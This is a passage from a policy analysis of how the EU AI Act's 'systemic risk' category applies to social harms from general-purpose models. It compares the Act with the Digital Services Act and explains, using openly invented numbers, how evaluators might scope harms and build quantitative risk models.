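The Commission has given hints in both directions about how closely a model's effects must depend on its capabilities. Its guidelines of July 2025 assume, according to Hacker and colleagues, that high-impact capabilities belong to the most advanced models and don't include generic ones such as writing text. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) summarised the Commission's description as models with very advanced computing capabilities that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. That summary includes both capabilities and effects but doesn't specify how closely the effects must depend on the capabilities.

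On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, the Commission issued a statement giving examples of large-scale harm that providers must address. It lists the four specified risks and, as a fifth item, "threats to fundamental rights" (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026; quoted in Fortune, 2026).

For supporters of the wide reading, this is the most encouraging thing the Commission has published, because it would be a strange item to include if the Commission believed that rights harms almost never qualify. But a press statement isn't legal guidance and can't add a fifth risk to Appendix 1.4. The phrase may only repeat Article 3(65), which names fundamental rights. The same passage refers to "the most advanced" models, as do the Commission's answers on enforcement powers. The Commission doesn't appear to have published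 any guidance in 2026 on what "specific" means.

The Commission's actions also leave it unclear whether social harms can be systemic risks. It paid for a separate contract on sociotechnical risks, which would make little sense if it thought none could be systemic. But its first formal requests to providers concerned security, outside evaluation, monitoring, copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

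The AI Office could make progress without settling the meaning of "systemic". Under Measure 2.1, signatories compiling their list of risks must take into account relevant information that the AI Office sends them or publishes. If the consortium finds, for example, that newer models skew voting advice more than older ones, the AI Office could pass on the finding while keeping the test secret. Signatories would then have to consider the finding when identifying risks, though they could still reach a different conclusion.

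### The Digital Services Act's idea of systemic risk

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, also uses the term "systemic risk" but does not define it. Article 34 instead lists four categories that platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's well-being.

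A social harm fits the DSA's scheme far more easily than the AI Act's. The DSA has no condition about advanced capabilities or the Union market, although it rests on the same treaty article as the AI Act. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the DSA identifies systemic risk better. Its critics reply that an open list without a definition lets political pressure and negotiation with the platforms determine what systemic risk means. CDT also cites an early analysis of platforms' published risk assessments, which found that the assessments concentrated on what users post and neglected the design of the services.

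The DSA covers services and Article 55 of the AI Act covers models, so a chatbot that a company offers on its own website may escape the DSA entirely, even when a search engine using the same model does not. When a very large platform builds in a model, recital 118 of the AI Act suggests presuming that the AI Act's risk duties are fulfilled, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA doesn't cover. Hacker and colleagues think this works only if the platform assesses the model and the platform together, because a recommendation system can spread a model's error to millions of people.

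The table shows where five difficult cases would fit in each law. All five have an entry in the Code's open list, and four fit in the DSA if the harm occurs on a very large platform or search engine.

| Harm | Example in Appendix 1.1 of the Code | Closest category in Article 34 of the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Biased assessment of job applicants | Non-discrimination | Fundamental rights |
| Skewed voting advice | Democratic processes; false content | Civic debate and elections |
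| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Public mental health | Public health and well-being |
| Sexual images made without consent | Named expressly | Illegal content; gender-based violence |
| Concentration of economic power | Concentration of power; economic security | None |

### Biased assessment of job applicants

Suppose that several recruitment tools use the same general-purpose model, which ranks applicants lower when their names suggest a foreign background. The harm affects a fundamental right. It also affects the market because, as Hacker and colleagues point out, biased selection keeps workers out of jobs that suit them. It spreads along the value chain, since each tool inherits the model's bias. Whether the harm is a systemic risk therefore depends on the capability condition.

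Discrimination in hiring probably fails the test on the narrow reading, because older models also discriminate and ranking applications takes no frontier ability. On the wide reading it passes easily, because employers trust better models more and use them for more decisions. If evaluators compare levels of risk, the answer depends on evidence that Hacker and colleagues describe as mixed. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, while implicit bias seems to increase with size in the Llama and GPT families. They conclude that large-scale discrimination does count as a systemic risk, but they rely heavily on wide deployment and users' trust, so their conclusion is much weaker if reach doesn't count.

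The alternative protection isn't yet available, because the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover fields including employment, don't apply until December 2027, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Those rules may also cover general-purpose products. DLA Piper (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if it otherwise promotes them. The duties would still fall on the provider of the system, and would apply to the company that made the model only if it also provides the system.

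### Skewed voting advice

The hypothetical chatbot that gives skewed voting advice could come under Article 55 in two ways. If the skew is harmful manipulation, every signatory has to assess it. If it is only an error, it must qualify as a systemic risk through the open list.

Appendix 1.4 describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting on large populations or important decision-makers. This covers a chatbot that someone has trained or instructed to push voters towards one party. It doesn't seem to cover a chatbot that gives bad advice because its training data contained little about small parties, since that distortion isn't strategic.

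The Code's glossary makes this distinction less clear. It defines deception as model behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", which requires no intention. A consistent skew gives many voters the false belief that a certain party is closest to their views, so it could be deception even if it came from a gap in the training data. Only the word "strategic" would then keep the case out of the compulsory category. A cautious provider would therefore examine the skew as possible manipulation until it could rule that out.

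If the case is only an error, the capability condition is again the obstacle, and the evidence that it is met is weaker than for hiring. Models generally invent fewer facts as they improve, and Hacker and colleagues cite a comparison in which the rate fell from 40% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-4. The risk is therefore not systemic on the narrow reading, but it can be on the wide reading, because a better model argues more convincingly and more voters consult it. On a comparison of levels, an evaluator would have to show that the extra persuasiveness outweighs the reduction in errors. Hacker and colleagues regard this route as a "narrow road" at best for invented facts in general.

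The requirement of a significant impact on the Union market is also hard to meet, because a voter who chooses the wrong party causes no obvious economic harm. A regulator would have to rely on either the broader interpretation of "Union market" or the model's reach.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Some people rely on a chatbot for company so much that it damages their health or relationships. Whether this harm is a systemic risk may depend on the value chain condition. If the dependence comes from one app's design, such as an invented personality or messages that urge the user to return, the problem is confined to that product, but if it comes from a warm, flattering manner that the provider trained into the model, the problem may spread to every product built on the model.

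Under the Code, providers assess models, not finished systems, but they should consider how others can be expected to build the model into software. A provider that knows its model is popular with makers of companion apps would therefore struggle to argue that users' dependence on those apps is entirely the app makers' responsibility.

People can grow attached to much simpler chatbots, so the narrow reading would probably exclude this harm unless frontier abilities produced a distinctly stronger attachment. Long memory or a natural voice might do this, but an evaluator would have to compare the new model with an older one to find out. The wide reading requires only that such features deepen the attachment or that more people use them.

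Under the Code, a signatory must report serious harm to a person's mental health within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. On the narrow reading, a company could therefore have to report individual cases of a harm it never had to assess in advance, which would look odd.

### Sexual images made without consent

The capability condition decides this case too. The harm is severe, it violates fundamental rights, and the Code names it as an example. But severity is not enough if older models pose the same risk, and Hacker and colleagues mention "nudification" by image models that are far from the frontier. The harm is therefore not systemic on the narrow reading. A comparison of levels would probably give the same answer, unless newer models made the images much easier to produce or harder to recognise as fakes.

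Under the wide reading, the harm counts as a systemic risk because of the model's reach. When users of X had its chatbot Grok make sexualised images of people, the combination of a model with a very large social network mattered more than the model's sophistication. The DSA applies directly to such a platform, and the Commission opened an investigation of X under that law in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*. From December 2026 the AI Act will also ban AI systems that generate such images. The DSA and the ban make it less important to call the harm a systemic risk, although neither requires a model's provider to study the risk before release, as Article 55 would.

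### Concentration of economic power

A few companies might gain so much economic power from advanced models that other firms, and perhaps governments, come to depend on them. Of the five cases, this one most easily meets the capability condition. If a company gains its advantage because its model can do work that no other model can, the risk arises at the frontier and may qualify even under the narrow reading. The market condition is also easy to meet.

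It can be hard to tell whether the risk comes from the model. A company's power may rest on its data centres, its exclusive contracts or its hold over an older product such as an operating system. The definition concerns risks specific to what models can do, so those sources of power don't count by themselves. On the wide reading, the risk would qualify if the model's capability or reach strengthened the company's position. On the narrow reading, an investigator would have to isolate the advantage that comes from frontier capability, which would be very hard.

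The harm would also build up over years, whereas a company must complete its assessment before it releases a model. Under the Code's precautionary principle, signatories should consider how adoption and research are likely to develop when they identify risks, so a lack of present damage does not justify omitting the risk. But a provider assessing this risk must judge whether its own commercial success endangers society, and the Commission has no second route under the DSA if the provider decides that it doesn't.

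## Choosing which harms to examine first

Even with a settled list of the social harms that legally count as systemic, the AI Office's contractors would have far too much to test. Suppose a team lists 12 harms a general-purpose model might cause, each of which could appear in any of the EU's 24 official languages and in 10 contexts of use, such as recruitment, schoolwork or advice before an election. That makes 12 × 24 × 10 = 2,880 combinations. At only €1,000 each, testing a single model would cost €2.88 million, more than twice the budget of the sociotechnical lot.

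The team therefore has to leave out almost all possible harms before it has any results. This step, usually called scoping, deserves care because readers can easily mistake a lack of findings about an unexamined harm for a sign that the risk is low.

### The Code's list of sources

Measure 3.1 of the Code of Practice requires signatories to gather "model-independent information", which is information not tied to one model. The copy of the Code hosted by Zacherl gives eight example methods and leaves signatories to decide how broadly and deeply to use them. The measure binds providers, but a contractor can use the same list to check that it has not relied on only one kind of evidence. The table applies the list to the invented chatbot that gives skewed voting advice.

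| Method in Measure 3.1 | What it could add on skewed voting advice |
|---|---|
| Web searches | Complaints and screenshots that voters have posted |
| Literature reviews | Published taxonomies; studies of voting advice |
| Market analyses | Which chatbots people use in each country |
| Reviews of training data | How much text about small parties the model learned from |
| Incident data and databases | Earlier cases of wrong election information |
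| Forecasts of general trends | Whether more voters will ask chatbots by the next election |
| Expert interviews or panels | How specialists rank this harm against others |
| Lay interviews, surveys, community consultation | What voters ask, and whether they would notice a mismatch |

An outside team can do most of this without the provider's help, except for reviewing the training data. The list omits fundamental-rights impact assessment, a common method for the same purpose.

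### Published taxonomies

The easiest place to start is an existing list of risks. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) adopted the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, searched academic databases and narrowed 1,781 documents to 86. From these they drew 13 categories of risk, including discrimination and harms to democracy, the economy and the environment, and 50 sources of risk. The sources are probably more useful for designing tests, because many suggest how harm occurs. For example, automation bias leads people to trust a machine's output without checking it, and the dominance of a few models spreads the same error widely.

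*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects existing lists of AI risks in a database at MIT. The database has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into 24 subdomains. The average framework covers only 8 of these subdomains, so a team that works from a single published list will probably miss most of them.

Both lists can be read in days, but neither helps much with ranking harms. Uuk and colleagues list their categories alphabetically and take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible, while Slattery and colleagues did not record likelihood or severity. How often a risk appears in the literature mainly reflects what researchers have chosen to write about. Both groups also left out work in languages other than English. Uuk and Slattery are co-authors on both papers, so the lists are not independent, and agreement between them is weaker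 confirmation than it looks.

### Incident databases

An incident database collects reports of past harm, often from the news. It can show that a harm is real, who suffered it and how it happened, and searching it takes little effort.

Counting incidents misses harms that nobody notices. Sexual images made without consent have an identifiable victim and attract reporters, but a job applicant whom a biased model ranks too low seldom finds out why she heard nothing. Uuk and colleagues include this problem among their 50 sources of risk, noting that harm from AI often appears subtly or over a long period. The count is also a poor measure of how often a harm occurs, because it depends on press coverage, and a new model has no past incidents to count.

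The serious incident reports that signatories send to the AI Office are a better source than the public databases. Signatories must describe the harm, the affected group and the chain of events, along with any relevant pattern they have found through monitoring, including near misses. If contractors could read these reports in confidence, they could check their list against them, although the reports cover only what providers notice.

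### Panels of experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, they see the group's ratings and reasons and may revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study, run in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, that covered the 24 subdomains of the MIT database. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

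Dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks all had a mean severity rating of 3.49 out of 5. Concentration of power had 3.47 and false information 3.44. The 0.05 gap between first place and fifth is too small to justify choosing one of these harms over another. The order also depends on the question asked. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence, came 20th by severity but 8th when experts named the three risks that worried them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may give weight to risks outside their own field, or to concerns the severity scale does not fully capture. The scale may also favour sudden disasters, since its top level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues concede that respondents may find such thresholds easier to picture for security risks than for gradual social change.

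Delphi studies take a lot of organising. Saeri's team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Of all 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds. A small consortium could more realistically run two rounds with about twenty people. It should also ask them how easy each risk would be to reduce, which Saeri's team did not ask. Experts can also estimate probabilities, but that is part of building the risk model.

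The panel's membership was also limited. The panel judged AI users and the wider public to be the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, but members needed two years of relevant professional work or three research contributions to join. About 79% of members came from Europe or North America.

### Fundamental-rights impact assessment

Assessors using this method start from a list of legal rights, such as those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and consider whose rights a particular use of AI could affect, how seriously, and what remedy those people would have. Article 27 of the AI Act requires such an assessment from some organisations that use high-risk systems, chiefly public bodies and private firms that provide public services. Few of these assessments are likely to exist yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

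A rights assessment is more precise about people than a taxonomy is. For biased recruitment, it would identify the groups at risk and might show that a rejected applicant cannot challenge a ranking she never sees. It requires lawyers who know the field, and it covers one use at a time. That is awkward for a general-purpose model, because the assessor has to pick a use before starting, and that choice is part of what scoping is meant to settle. Rights assessments also work less well for harms that don't fall on particular individuals, such as a slightly distorted election.

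### Asking the people affected

The Code's last method covers interviews, surveys and community consultation, including with vulnerable groups. These can reveal uses that specialists have not thought of. In the voting example, a team might learn that many naturalised citizens ask their questions in Turkish or Arabic, which are not among the 24 official languages and so would be missing from the 2,880 combinations.

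Consultation takes more time and money than reading. The team has to find people, pay them, hire interpreters and build trust, which takes months. Those who come forward may not be typical, and people cannot report harms they don't notice. For example, a voter who receives skewed advice may be satisfied with it. Consultation is therefore better for finding the contexts and consequences of harms than for establishing how common they are.

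### Ranking the harms

Once a team has its list, it needs to compare the entries on the same terms. Six questions cover most of what matters:

- *Reach.* How many people could the harm affect?
- *Severity.* How bad is it for each person or for society?
- *Reversibility.* Can anyone undo it, and how quickly?
- *Who bears it.* Does it fall on people who are already badly placed to cope?
- *Added effect.* How much does the model add to what already happens without it?
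- *Value of a test.* Could a result change what the provider or the AI Office does?

The first three questions overlap with the four criteria that Hacker and colleagues propose for recognising systemic risk: scale, irreversibility, harm to a collective beyond the sum of individual injuries, and complexity that lets a failure spread. A team can count collective harm under severity. For the fourth question, MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the Delphi results, splits vulnerability into exposure, meaning how much people depend on or come into contact with AI, and sensitivity, meaning how badly the harm would hurt them. The question about added effect helps a team avoid blaming a model for an old problem. Recruiters discriminated before chatbots existed, for example, so the team needs to assess how much the model changes that discrimination.

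The table scores three harms from 1 to 5, where 5 is the strongest reason to examine the harm first. The scores are invented.

| | Skewed voting advice | Biased assessment of job applicants | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Severity | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Difficulty of reversing | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Burden on vulnerable people | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Added effect | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Value of a test | 5 | 3 | 1 |
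| **Total, equal weights** | **21** | **20** | **19** |
| **Total, severity and burden doubled** | **26** | **28** | **27** |
| **Total, added effect doubled as well** | **29** | **30** | **31** |

Each harm comes first under one of the three weightings, always by a single point, so one disputed score could change the order. Adding the scores also treats a step from 1 to 2 as equal to a step from 4 to 5, though nobody has shown that they are equal.

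The last question has too much influence on the ranking. Voting advice scores 5 because a test with made-up voters is quick and the provider could correct the fault before an election. Dependence scores 1 because it may take months to study, by which time the provider may have replaced the model. If the team drops that row and weights the others equally, the order reverses. Dependence comes first with 18, recruitment has 17, and voting advice falls from first to last with 16.

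A better procedure is to rank harms on the first five questions and use the sixth to choose the method. A harm that scores high but can't be tested quickly needs a user study that starts early. If no feasible study could change a decision, the team should record the harm as untested and explain why.

The choice of weights remains a matter of judgement. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, cited by Hacker and colleagues, argue that different disciplines can legitimately model systemic risks in incompatible ways, and that regulators have no principled way to make them agree. The team can at least choose several sets of weights before it sees the scores, and report which harms stay near the top under all of them.

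The team still has to choose languages and contexts. Running one light test for each of three harms in each of the EU's 24 official languages, in a single context, takes 72 tests, which is manageable. The team can then test more thoroughly in the languages where the results look worst.

### How much testing is proportionate

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, examines how much evaluation a regulator can justifiably require of a provider. Half of its 22 authors work for the AI Office or the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They wrote in a personal capacity, and *New paper in Science* (2026), a notice on the Commission's Knowledge4Policy website, adds that the paper does not commit the AI Office. Still, it is the best available indication of how the office's staff think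 about the question.

The paper starts from proportionality, a binding principle of EU law under which a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It turns each condition into a question about tests:

- A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. It should be realistic, sensitive enough to detect changes in performance, specific to the risk, and rigorous as measurement.
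- It is necessary if no other test gives at least as much information for a lower burden. Burden includes the money, computing power and staff time a test needs, and how far it intrudes on the provider's business, its infrastructure or its users.
- It is balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the information, given how risky the model seems and how large the provider is.

Mougan and colleagues propose starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones when the first results are inconclusive or suggest higher risk. They illustrate this with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. HonestCyberEval, which needs the fewest resources, gives the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. BountyBench is closer to an expert's working conditions but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers more flaws and appears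 to need the most resources. A model that fails even when given the relevant code is unlikely to succeed in the real world, so a regulator might require HonestCyberEval first and more tests only if the model does well.

This reasoning doesn't transfer easily to social harms, and the paper gives no social example. Incompetence is reassuring in cyber offence but can be the harm in voting advice, since a chatbot that knows nothing about small parties will mislead their potential voters. A quick test can therefore reveal a problem, but stopping after a good result would be a mistake, because real voters' questions are vaguer than made-up ones and voters may misread a correct answer.

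The method also compares tests for a single risk, so a team can't use it to decide whether to examine recruitment or elections first. Mougan and colleagues do suggest concentrating on specific cases that represent a much wider range. That is sensible, but social harms may vary so much by language and institution that a result in German is weak evidence about Maltese. They also focus mainly on the burden on the provider, but a study of emotional dependence takes time from volunteers and community groups too, and may distress them.

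Mougan and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a good way to measure the information a test provides or to weigh it against the burden. For cyber tests, an evaluator can at least compare the number and realism of the flaws, but it is hard to say what unit would measure the information from a consultation with forty voters.

### How scoping goes wrong

The most common temptation is to choose harms because a benchmark (a ready-made public test) already exists for them. Signs of this include a scoping document that names tests before it describes anyone being harmed, and a list of harms that matches the available tests. A team can avoid this by ranking the harms before looking for benchmarks, and by judging the value of testing for a harm by what it could build within its contract rather than what it could download.

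If reach means the number of people affected, harms in Maltese or Estonian will always rank below similar harms in German. Measuring reach as a share of a country's voters or job applicants corrects this. It also suits elections better, because a chatbot with few users can still distort a national vote in a small country. A report that presents results for English, French and German as European also neglects smaller languages.

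When lists of harms overlap, a team can count the same harm more than once. Skewed voting advice, for example, could be listed as false information, damage to democracy and manipulation, and so take up three places in the ranking. Slattery and colleagues describe this problem and its reverse, where one word covers different risks. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens. Two entries are probably the same harm if they share the same model behaviour, victims and remedy. Duplication can also arise between laws. Hacker and colleagues report critics' concern that companies will face overlapping assessments under the AI Act, the DSA and the rules on media and elections. A team should therefore check what a large platform has already assessed before starting a new assessment.

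Teams also tend to fix the scope before they hear from the people affected. The Commission's list of tasks begins with workshops between the contractor and the AI Office, and the risk model may be largely settled by the time these end. People consulted after that can comment on the wording but not on which harms were chosen. The clearest sign of this problem is that the list of harms is the same before and after the consultation. A team can avoid it by holding its first interviews before ranking the harms and reserving some of the testing budget, perhaps a fifth, for harms that nobody on the team had listed.

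## Building the risk model

Once a team has chosen which harms to examine, it has to work out how an AI model could cause each one. Otherwise, it can't tell which tests are worth running or what their results would mean.

### What the Code and the tender ask for

The Code of Practice, in the edition that Zacherl hosts, defines systemic risk modelling as a structured process for specifying "pathways through which a systemic risk stemming from a model might materialise". Under Measure 2.2, a signatory writes scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified, deciding for itself how many to write and in how much detail. Under Measure 3.3, it builds a risk model from those scenarios, using methods that are at least "state of the art". Under Measure 3.4, it separately estimates the probability and severity of the harm, which it may express as a range of percentages and euros or as a word such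 as "moderate".

The Code doesn't name a state-of-the-art method. Jackson, Raman and colleagues conclude in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that specialists don't agree on one either. A signatory therefore has a lot of freedom in choosing a method.

In its tender, the European Commission asked contractors to produce risk scenarios, a risk model and thresholds in workshops with the AI Office. These are meant to guide the later work on tests. Technopolis Group has announced that it will develop a risk-modelling approach for sociotechnical harms, but has not said which methods it will use.

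Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, treat scenarios and estimates as parts of one exercise. They complain that in current practice, people who estimate without scenarios end up measuring whatever is easy to measure, and that scenarios without estimates don't help anyone decide which risks to prioritise. They reserve the term "threat modelling" for cases with an adversary who intends harm. Most sociotechnical harms have no adversary; a recruiter who relies on a biased ranking, for example, usually just wants to hire good staff.

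### A workshop from start to finish

The most detailed published procedure comes from Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, the non-profit that is also a partner on the CBRN lot. Their procedure has six steps:

1. choose the scenarios;
2. break each one into parts that someone can estimate;
3. estimate the risk without AI;
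4. choose indicators, such as test scores, that bear on each part;
5. ask experts how AI changes each part;
6. combine the parts into an overall estimate.

They designed it for the Code's four specified risks and have tried it mainly on cyber attacks. They don't claim that it suits diffuse risks that build up through knock-on effects, such as disruption of the labour market. A team working on social harms can still work in the same order. The rest of this subsection does so for the chatbot that gives skewed voting advice, using invented numbers throughout.

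The team first has to decide who attends the workshop. Jackson and colleagues found that the people who know a field are often not the people who know how AI changes it, so a workshop needs both. About ten people would be enough for a workshop on voting advice: a political scientist who studies how voters decide, an evaluator who has tested chatbots, an election official, a lawyer, people from groups likely to ask for advice in a minority language, the AI Office staff who will use the result, and a facilitator. The provider knows the most about how people use its product, but the workshop also shapes tests that the Commission wants to keep private, so it's safer for the AI Office to ask the provider for user figures in writing than to invite it.

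The group then writes the harm down in one sentence. "Damage to democracy" is too vague, because nobody could say afterwards whether it had happened. A usable version would be: "In the next national election, voters who ask a chatbot which party suits them vote for one that matches their views less well, because its answer was skewed." This specifies who is harmed, when and how, and sets votes as the unit. Murray and colleagues chose US dollars in their cyber work. The choice of unit matters because a team that counts votes will not detect a loss of trust in elections.

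Next, the group draws the pathway. Touzet and colleagues want a scenario to name the source of the harm, the conditions that must hold, the events in causal order (including what people do), the barriers that might stop those events, and the final harm. In the shortest complete chain for voting advice, a voter asks a chatbot, the chatbot runs on the model in question, the answer is skewed, and the voter follows it.

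The step "follows the answer" could be split into "trusts it", "doesn't check the party's programme" and "still remembers it on election day". Murray and colleagues split a step only until an expert can estimate each part, and they leave a step whole when data exist for the whole but not for the parts. More detail shows where a remedy might work, but it also lets each expert imagine a different mechanism, and the combined estimate may then not describe any situation that could occur.

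The group then marks the evidence at each step, so that a figure from an electoral roll doesn't look as solid as a guess.

| Step | First estimate | Range | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in the election | 10 million | Treated as known | Electoral roll |
| Ask a chatbot which party to choose | 5% | 5–15% | Voter surveys |
| Use the model in question | 60% | Treated as known | User figures from providers |
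| Receive a skewed answer | 20% | 20–50% | Tests of the model |
| Follow the skewed answer | 5% | 2–20% | Studies of users; expert judgement |

On the first estimates, 500,000 people ask a chatbot for voting advice and 300,000 of them use the model in question. Of these, 60,000 get a skewed answer and 3,000 follow it. So the model leads to 3,000 votes for parties that don't match the voters' views.

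Using the lowest value at every step gives 1,200 votes, and using the highest gives 90,000, or 75 times as many. The first estimate of 3,000 is near the bottom of this range because the team used the lowest value for two of the steps. Reporting only that estimate would give readers too reassuring a picture.

Multiplying the extremes exaggerates the spread, since the team is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction at every step. The usual remedy is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each step from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the steps are independent, and a following rate between 2% and 4% is as likely as one between 10% and 20%, with the other ranges treated the same way. Then 90% of the results fall between about 2,900 and 37,000 votes, which is still a 13-fold spread.

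The last task is to find the step that matters most. One way is to suppose that a study has confirmed the first estimate for one step, then see how much uncertainty remains.

| Step settled | Remaining range of votes | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,200–90,000 | 75 |
| 5% ask a chatbot | 1,200–30,000 | 25 |
| 20% of answers are skewed | 1,200–36,000 | 30 |
| 5% follow the answer | 3,000–22,500 | 7.5 |

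Most of the uncertainty comes from how many users follow the advice, which no test of the model alone can measure. Even a perfect test of the answers would leave a 30-fold range. This is a strong reason to start studying users early, even though testing the model is quicker.

Because the steps are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the harm, so the best place to intervene may not be the most uncertain step. The provider can reduce the skew by correcting the model, but it has much less control over how many people ask. Research money should go first to measuring how often people follow the answers, which is the most uncertain step, while remedies may well focus on the answers.

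The threshold for responding to a risk also depends on the risk model. Suppose the AI Office wanted to respond once a model misdirected 10,000 votes. Under the first estimates, 67% of answers would have to be skewed. With the highest values for asking and following, 6% would be enough. A threshold for a test score is therefore hard to defend if nobody has narrowed the estimates for the steps that come after the score.

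Whether misdirected votes change the result also depends on which parties lose and gain them. If the skew sends voters to many different parties, the effects partly cancel out. If it moves all 3,000 from one party to its closest rival, the gap between the two changes by 6,000, because one party loses 3,000 votes and the other gains them.

### Choosing a technique

The workshop above used a causal chain, the simplest kind of risk model. It suits harms that result from a fixed sequence of steps, all of them necessary. It doesn't show alternative causes, so a team that wants to know why the harm happens needs a different kind of model.

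A fault tree works backwards from a harm to its causes, which it connects with "and" and "or". Nuclear engineers have used the method since the 1970s. In the voting example, the harm requires that a voter asks, the answer is skewed, and the voter follows it. The answer could be skewed because the model learned little about small parties, because its training made it favour some positions, or because the company that built the chatbot gave it one-sided instructions or search results. Analysts use the tree to find the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the harm. Here there are three, one for each source of skew, and all three include a voter who follows the answer. Better training data would remove only one of them, whereas anything that led voters to check the answer would make all three less likely.

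Touzet and colleagues give their own election example, with a disinformation campaign as the top event. The branches include convincing fake media, human overseers who fail to spot the fakes, and recommendation algorithms that amplify them. This example involves an attacker, but the tree follows the same logic without one.

An event tree runs forwards from a starting event and branches at each barrier. Suppose the 60,000 voters with skewed answers divide equally between a product that links to the parties' programmes and one that doesn't. If 2% follow the answer where there is a link and 8% where there is none, the branches give 600 and 2,400 votes. The total is still 3,000, but the team now knows that four fifths of the harm occurs where there is no link. If the link causes the difference, adding it everywhere would cut the total to 1,200. An event tree fits best when the team wants to compare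 safeguards. A "bow-tie" diagram has a fault tree on the left, the critical event in the middle and an event tree on the right. It is a good way to show a whole pathway to people who don't build risk models.

All of these become misleading when the steps depend on each other, as they often do in social harms. Undecided voters, for example, are more likely both to ask a chatbot and to follow its answer. Suppose 2 million voters are undecided, of whom 15% ask a chatbot and 8% would follow a skewed answer. Of the 8 million who have decided, 2.5% ask and 0.5% would follow. Across all voters, 2% would follow a skewed answer, and a team that took this rate from a survey of the general public would calculate 1,200 votes. But 300,000 of the 500,000 people who ask are undecided, so the rate among those who ask is 5% and the correct figure is 3,000 votes.

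A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram in which each box stands for something uncertain, and arrows run from each box to those it influences. Each box has a table giving the probability of each outcome for every combination of influences. The box for whether a voter is undecided would have one arrow to the box for asking and another to the box for following. When new evidence arrives, such as a survey, the team can revise the network, which updates the final estimate.

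Bayesian networks need many probabilities. A box with three yes-or-no influences needs eight, and one with ten needs 1,024. Jackson and colleagues point out that a standard network cannot contain a loop, so without extensions it can't show an effect that feeds back on its own cause.

There are two main options for modelling loops. The first is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which comes from the system safety tradition that Weidinger and colleagues also drew on. Analysts describe who controls what, what feedback they receive, and which actions would be unsafe. For the chatbot, an unsafe action might be releasing an update a week before the election without retesting, because voters' complaints reach the company that built the product but not the model's provider. Touzet and colleagues consider the method well suited to complex sociotechnical systems. It gives no probability, but it often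 reveals faults in supervision that a chain would miss. The second option, an agent-based model, simulates many voters, chatbots and parties reacting to one another. It can show effects that nobody programmed, but its results depend on invented rules of behaviour unless the team has good data on how people act.

For most social harms, it is probably sensible to start with a chain and add complexity only when a specific dependency or loop would change the answer.

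### Asking experts for probabilities

Where no data exist, the team has to ask experts for estimates. Asking them in turn in front of each other gives poor results, because the most senior or confident person tends to set the figure. Murray and colleagues use a variant of the Delphi method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts estimate alone, discuss their answers, and revise them in private, and the facilitator then combines the revised answers.

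For each quantity, an expert gives four figures: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the first two. Asking for the extremes as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence. For the voting example, the facilitator might ask, "Of 100 voters who receive a skewed answer, how many will vote for the party it names?" If an expert answers "2, 20, 5, and 80% confident", the team can use those figures in a simulation.

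Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer was paying attention. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them, and he objected to all three. A test of one reviewer is weak evidence, but the check takes almost no effort, and a workshop on social harms could copy it.

Researchers have also experimented with using language models in place of experts, since few people know both AI and a given field of risk. Jackson and colleagues consider this circular, because the model making the estimate is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. They also report research in which language models' estimates were biased towards well-represented contexts, which is a serious defect when assessing social harms. For example, a team that wants to know whether a chatbot serves Maltese voters worse than German ones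 shouldn't rely on a similar chatbot for the answer.

### What models of AI misuse can offer

In the most complete published example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyber attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt does. They first estimated each factor without AI, then how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from two public benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench.

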